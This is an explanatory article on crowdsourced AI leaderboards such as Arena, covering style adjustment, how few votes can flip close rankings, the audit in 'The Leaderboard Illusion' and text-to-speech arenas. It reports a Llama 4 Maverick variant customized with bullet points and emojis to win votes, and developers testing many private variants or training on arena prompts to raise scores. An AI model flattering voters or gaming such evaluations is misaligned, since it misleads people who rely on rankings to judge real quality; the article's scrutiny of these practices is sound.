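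Adjusting for answer length can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose A beats B in 57% of votes, a lead of 49 points, and A's answers are usually twice as long. If doubling the length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5, A's adjusted odds are (57/43)/1.5 = 0.88. A should then win only 47% of votes between answers of equal length, which puts it 21 points behind B.

The unadjusted ranking predicts which model visitors will vote for, given how the models actually write. The adjusted ranking estimates which model they would prefer if both wrote at the same length. This can penalize a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful detail. The adjustment covers only measured features, so a flattering tone can still win votes. The effect of style also varies by task, and Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search systems in August 2025 for that reason.

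In April 2025, the version of Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released to the public. Readers saw a familiar name on a different system, as they do when gesture papers retrain baselines. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "customized" to appeal to human preferences. According to Surge AI, the customized version answered the question "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis. The operators published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the public version as a separate entry.

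### How few votes separate neighbors

If the leading model is 5 points ahead of the second, it should win 50.7% of votes between the two. A study would need about 38,000 direct votes to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead.

Very few votes can reverse a small lead on a public leaderboard. If the leading model has 5,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, changing 36 of its wins to losses (0.7% of its votes) lowers its rating by about 5 points. Someone who can only add votes would need about 73 extra losses (1.5%) for the same effect.

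The operators hide model names during voting to prevent such manipulation, but Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked out which model had written an answer and voted accordingly. The operators also limit votes from each internet address and, since September 2025, have removed voters with statistically unusual patterns. They filter out prompts that ask a model for its name and discard many copies of the most common prompts. In July 2025, the filter for repeated prompts removed about 10% of all votes. Removing far fewer votes can swap two models that are next to each other in the ranking, although removing votes at random would rarely favor one model.

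The statistical method also matters. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) applied four ranking methods to the same crowdsourced votes and got different results. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* found that a statistical model that treats ties more carefully fits Arena's votes significantly better. None of this casts doubt on a lead of 100 points, but the top-ranked model often leads by much less.

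### Retired models and changing prompts

Operators cannot keep hundreds of old models running. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the operators listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of models with downloadable weights had dropped out, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

Votes on retired models still count toward the ratings and help connect newer models to each other. This is a problem because visitors' prompts change. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and non-English prompts overall rose from about 24% to 44% by January 2025.

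Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when a leaderboard retires a model and the mix of tasks then changes, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Suppose nine in ten prompts involve the first task, and the site then retires D. B has won 83% of their contests, so D's rating is far below B's. If nine in ten prompts later involve the second task, B would win only 27% of contests against D, but D no longer receives votes that could correct its rating. In the simulation, which used a different mix of tasks, retiring D changed the order of all four models.

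Weighting corrects for how often two models were compared, but it cannot supply votes on prompts that a retired model never received. Retiring too many models could also split the comparison graph into disconnected parts. Singh and colleagues simulated such a split but did not show that it had happened in Arena's own graph.

The operator can also change the mix of prompts. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two, and it began counting these votes in May. These contests have longer and harder prompts and involve more programming. Voters also favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates and removes both effects the same way it adjusts for style.

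A leaderboard's operator can drop old votes that no longer reflect how a model performs. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1. An operator can do this only while the model is still available for people to vote on.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues carried out the most detailed outside audit of the site, using data on 2 million contests up to April 2025. Several of them work for Cohere, which had entered its own language models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in how the site treated developers. They reported three advantages for large companies.

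The first was private testing, which let developers enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see the scores, and release only the best one. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. They identified the makers by asking the models, so some attributions may be wrong. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one developer that tested 27 variants before publishing one, which took second place.

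The second was unequal exposure. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, whereas no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Over the whole period, Google's models received about 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while all 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

The third follows from the other two, because developers receive the prompts that visitors send to their models and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts where an AI judges the answers. The version without Arena data beat a standard comparison model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The same two versions scored 66.5% and 65.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so the training helped with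 Arena prompts but did not improve general knowledge.

### The operators' reply

Arena's operators disputed much of this in their reply. They wrote that any developer could test variants, that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models in early 2025. The original rules support part of the second point. They were published by LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, and mention votes on models that had "never been on the leaderboard". But the operators also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old rules had not made this clear.

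Singh and colleagues and the operators report similar shares of contests for open models. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead, but the 8.8% covers only models that are open-source in the strict sense. Adding models with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues disagreed most with the leaderboard's operators about how much private testing raises a score. They give two figures from their simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20. The operators replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

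A rating based on 3,000 close votes has a standard error of about 6 points. If a developer enters 50 identical copies of a model, the luckiest should score about 14 points too high, which is near the operators' figure. For a developer to gain 100 points by entering 10 variants, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone cannot produce that much variation after thousands of votes, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the variants, which helps to explain the gap.

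Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their model Aya Vision 8B to the public leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The leaderboard's operators correctly pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise, but a developer who can keep the higher score benefits from that noise.

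The operators consider it good if testing helps developers find their best model, and it is good for users who share the voters' taste. But when the best of one company's 27 attempts is compared with a rival's only attempt, the result also depends on how many attempts each company could make. Willison criticized the operators' first responses for not addressing this selection, and noted that the public could learn from the hidden scores how well a company builds models.

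### Which rules changed

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive. New votes gradually reduce the error from a lucky start. If 3,000 old votes put a model 14 points too high and all of them stay in the calculation, 2,000 new votes reduce the error to about 9 points.

Arena now also lists retired models publicly. Developers who want a score at launch must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the tested one, and the model must stay available for at least 30 days. These rules address the kind of confusion that Llama 4 Maverick caused.

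Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to cap private variants and publish every score. Arena has done neither. Its policy allows several variants "subject to our system's constraints", and developers receive the results privately and can withdraw a model. Readers therefore still can't tell how many variants a company tried before the one listed.

Arena's business gives it a reason to keep developers happy. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. 杨 (2026), in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, reports that the customers are AI laboratories and other businesses, and that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. These figures are not evidence that any customer bought a better rank. Outsiders can check the ranking calculation because Arena has published its code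 and part of its votes, but they cannot check private tests missing from the data.

### Images, video and sound

Arena uses the same kind of vote for images and video, but who can judge differs somewhat. It first collected video votes on Discord, where people could vote on clips made from someone else's prompt. The site revealed the systems' names after two votes and discarded any later ones. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. That person knows best what the clip was supposed to show, whereas other people may have judged mainly how good it looked. The change may have altered what the ranking measures, even though the question stayed the same.

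The image leaderboard once had separate categories for prompts that visitors wrote and prompts that the site supplied. In February 2026, the site replaced them with categories by subject and began filtering out vague prompts. Filtering can make votes more consistent, but the rankings then reflect less of a system's ability to handle vague requests.

Design Arena, a separate voting site, had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, according to the investment research company Sacra. It too earns most of its money by selling private evaluations and preference data to AI developers.

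Voting on sound takes more patience than voting on pictures, because a visitor has to hear two recordings one after the other and remember the first. Comparing two three-minute songs takes six minutes, so a music site has to use short excerpts or accept that many people will vote before the end. Listeners cannot tell from an excerpt whether the whole song is coherent, and early votes favor songs with strong openings. For speech, visitors must also know the language well enough to notice mispronunciations, and an open site cannot easily check that they do.

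### Recruited raters for Indian languages

In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) kept the pairwise votes and the Bradley–Terry ranking but chose the raters and sentences themselves. They tested seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages, using 5,357 sentences. The raters were 1,915 native speakers who had passed a listening test and received training, and they made more than 120,000 comparisons.

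Each rater first chose the better of two clips, or marked both as good or both as bad. Once this answer was locked, the rater compared them on six qualities: intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, noise and faithfulness to the text. The table shows the overall ratings and those for three kinds of sentences. "Written out" sentences spell out all numbers and abbreviations, "symbols" sentences keep numerals and formulas, and "mixed" sentences include English words.

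| System | Languages | Overall | Written out | Symbols | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 10 | 1129 | 1120 | 1144 | 1135 |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 9 | 1056 | 1059 | 1044 | 1054 |
| Sonic 3 | 8 | 1051 | 1050 | 1049 | 1055 |
| Bulbul v3 Beta | 9 | 1022 | 1013 | 1048 | 1031 |
| Speech 2.8 HD | 2 | 994 | 1011 | 958 | 983 |
| GPT-4o mini TTS | 5 | 943 | 935 | 971 | 951 |
| IndicF5 | 10 | 806 | 850 | 785 | 813 |

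Gemini leads on every kind of sentence, but the order in the middle of the table depends on the kind. Bulbul is 47 points behind ElevenLabs when numbers are written out and level with it when they are not. An open site would mix these sentences in whatever proportion its visitors typed them. Anand and colleagues can report each kind separately, so a company that wants a voice to read phone numbers can look at the relevant column.

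The overall column needs more caution because Speech 2.8 HD was tested in only two languages and Gemini in all ten. The Bradley–Terry model puts both on one scale by assuming a system's strength is the same in every language, but the order of the middle systems changed between languages.

Expressiveness and intelligibility best predicted which clip raters preferred overall. Noise and unfaithfulness to the text were weaker predictors, probably because most of the systems rarely had these faults. The six ratings are not fully independent. Locking the first answer keeps raters from revising it, but after choosing a clip, they may favor it on every quality. Similarly, natural-looking gestures get high ratings for how well they fit the speech.

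Anand and colleagues also tested how many raters such a ranking needs by repeating it with smaller groups and looking for a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full result. About 100 raters were enough for seven systems, but five systems needed about 200. The smaller set may have needed more raters because of the measure. Swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.96 with seven systems, which still passes, but to 0.90 with five, which does not. Even with this many raters, the ratings could establish only the rough order, and small gaps remained uncertain.

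This control makes the study harder to update. Adding an eighth system would require new recordings and new votes from trained native speakers, while an open site could add it to the next day's contests.

### Private tests called arenas

Developers have also begun to use the word "arena" for their own tests. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes StepFun's "arena-style" evaluation of its own text-to-speech system. On 774 prompts, the system won 67.6% of pairwise comparisons with MiniMax 2.8 HD, ElevenLabs v3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS.

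The test shares some good features with a voting site. Listeners compared anonymous pairs in random order, and the team screened the listeners beforehand. But StepFun chose the three rivals, the prompts and the listeners. It also checked the ratings during the study and intervened when a listener's ratings differed strongly from the others'. These interventions make votes more consistent, but they can also train listeners to share the developer's taste.

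The result is an ordinary claim that a new system beats named rivals, and it has no connection to any public ranking despite the word "arena". The study by Anand and colleagues does not show where StepAudio would rank either, although it includes two of the rivals, ElevenLabs v3 and MiniMax's Speech 2.8 HD. Its ratings describe how those two systems speak Indian languages, and the 67.6% also includes wins over a third system that the study did not test.
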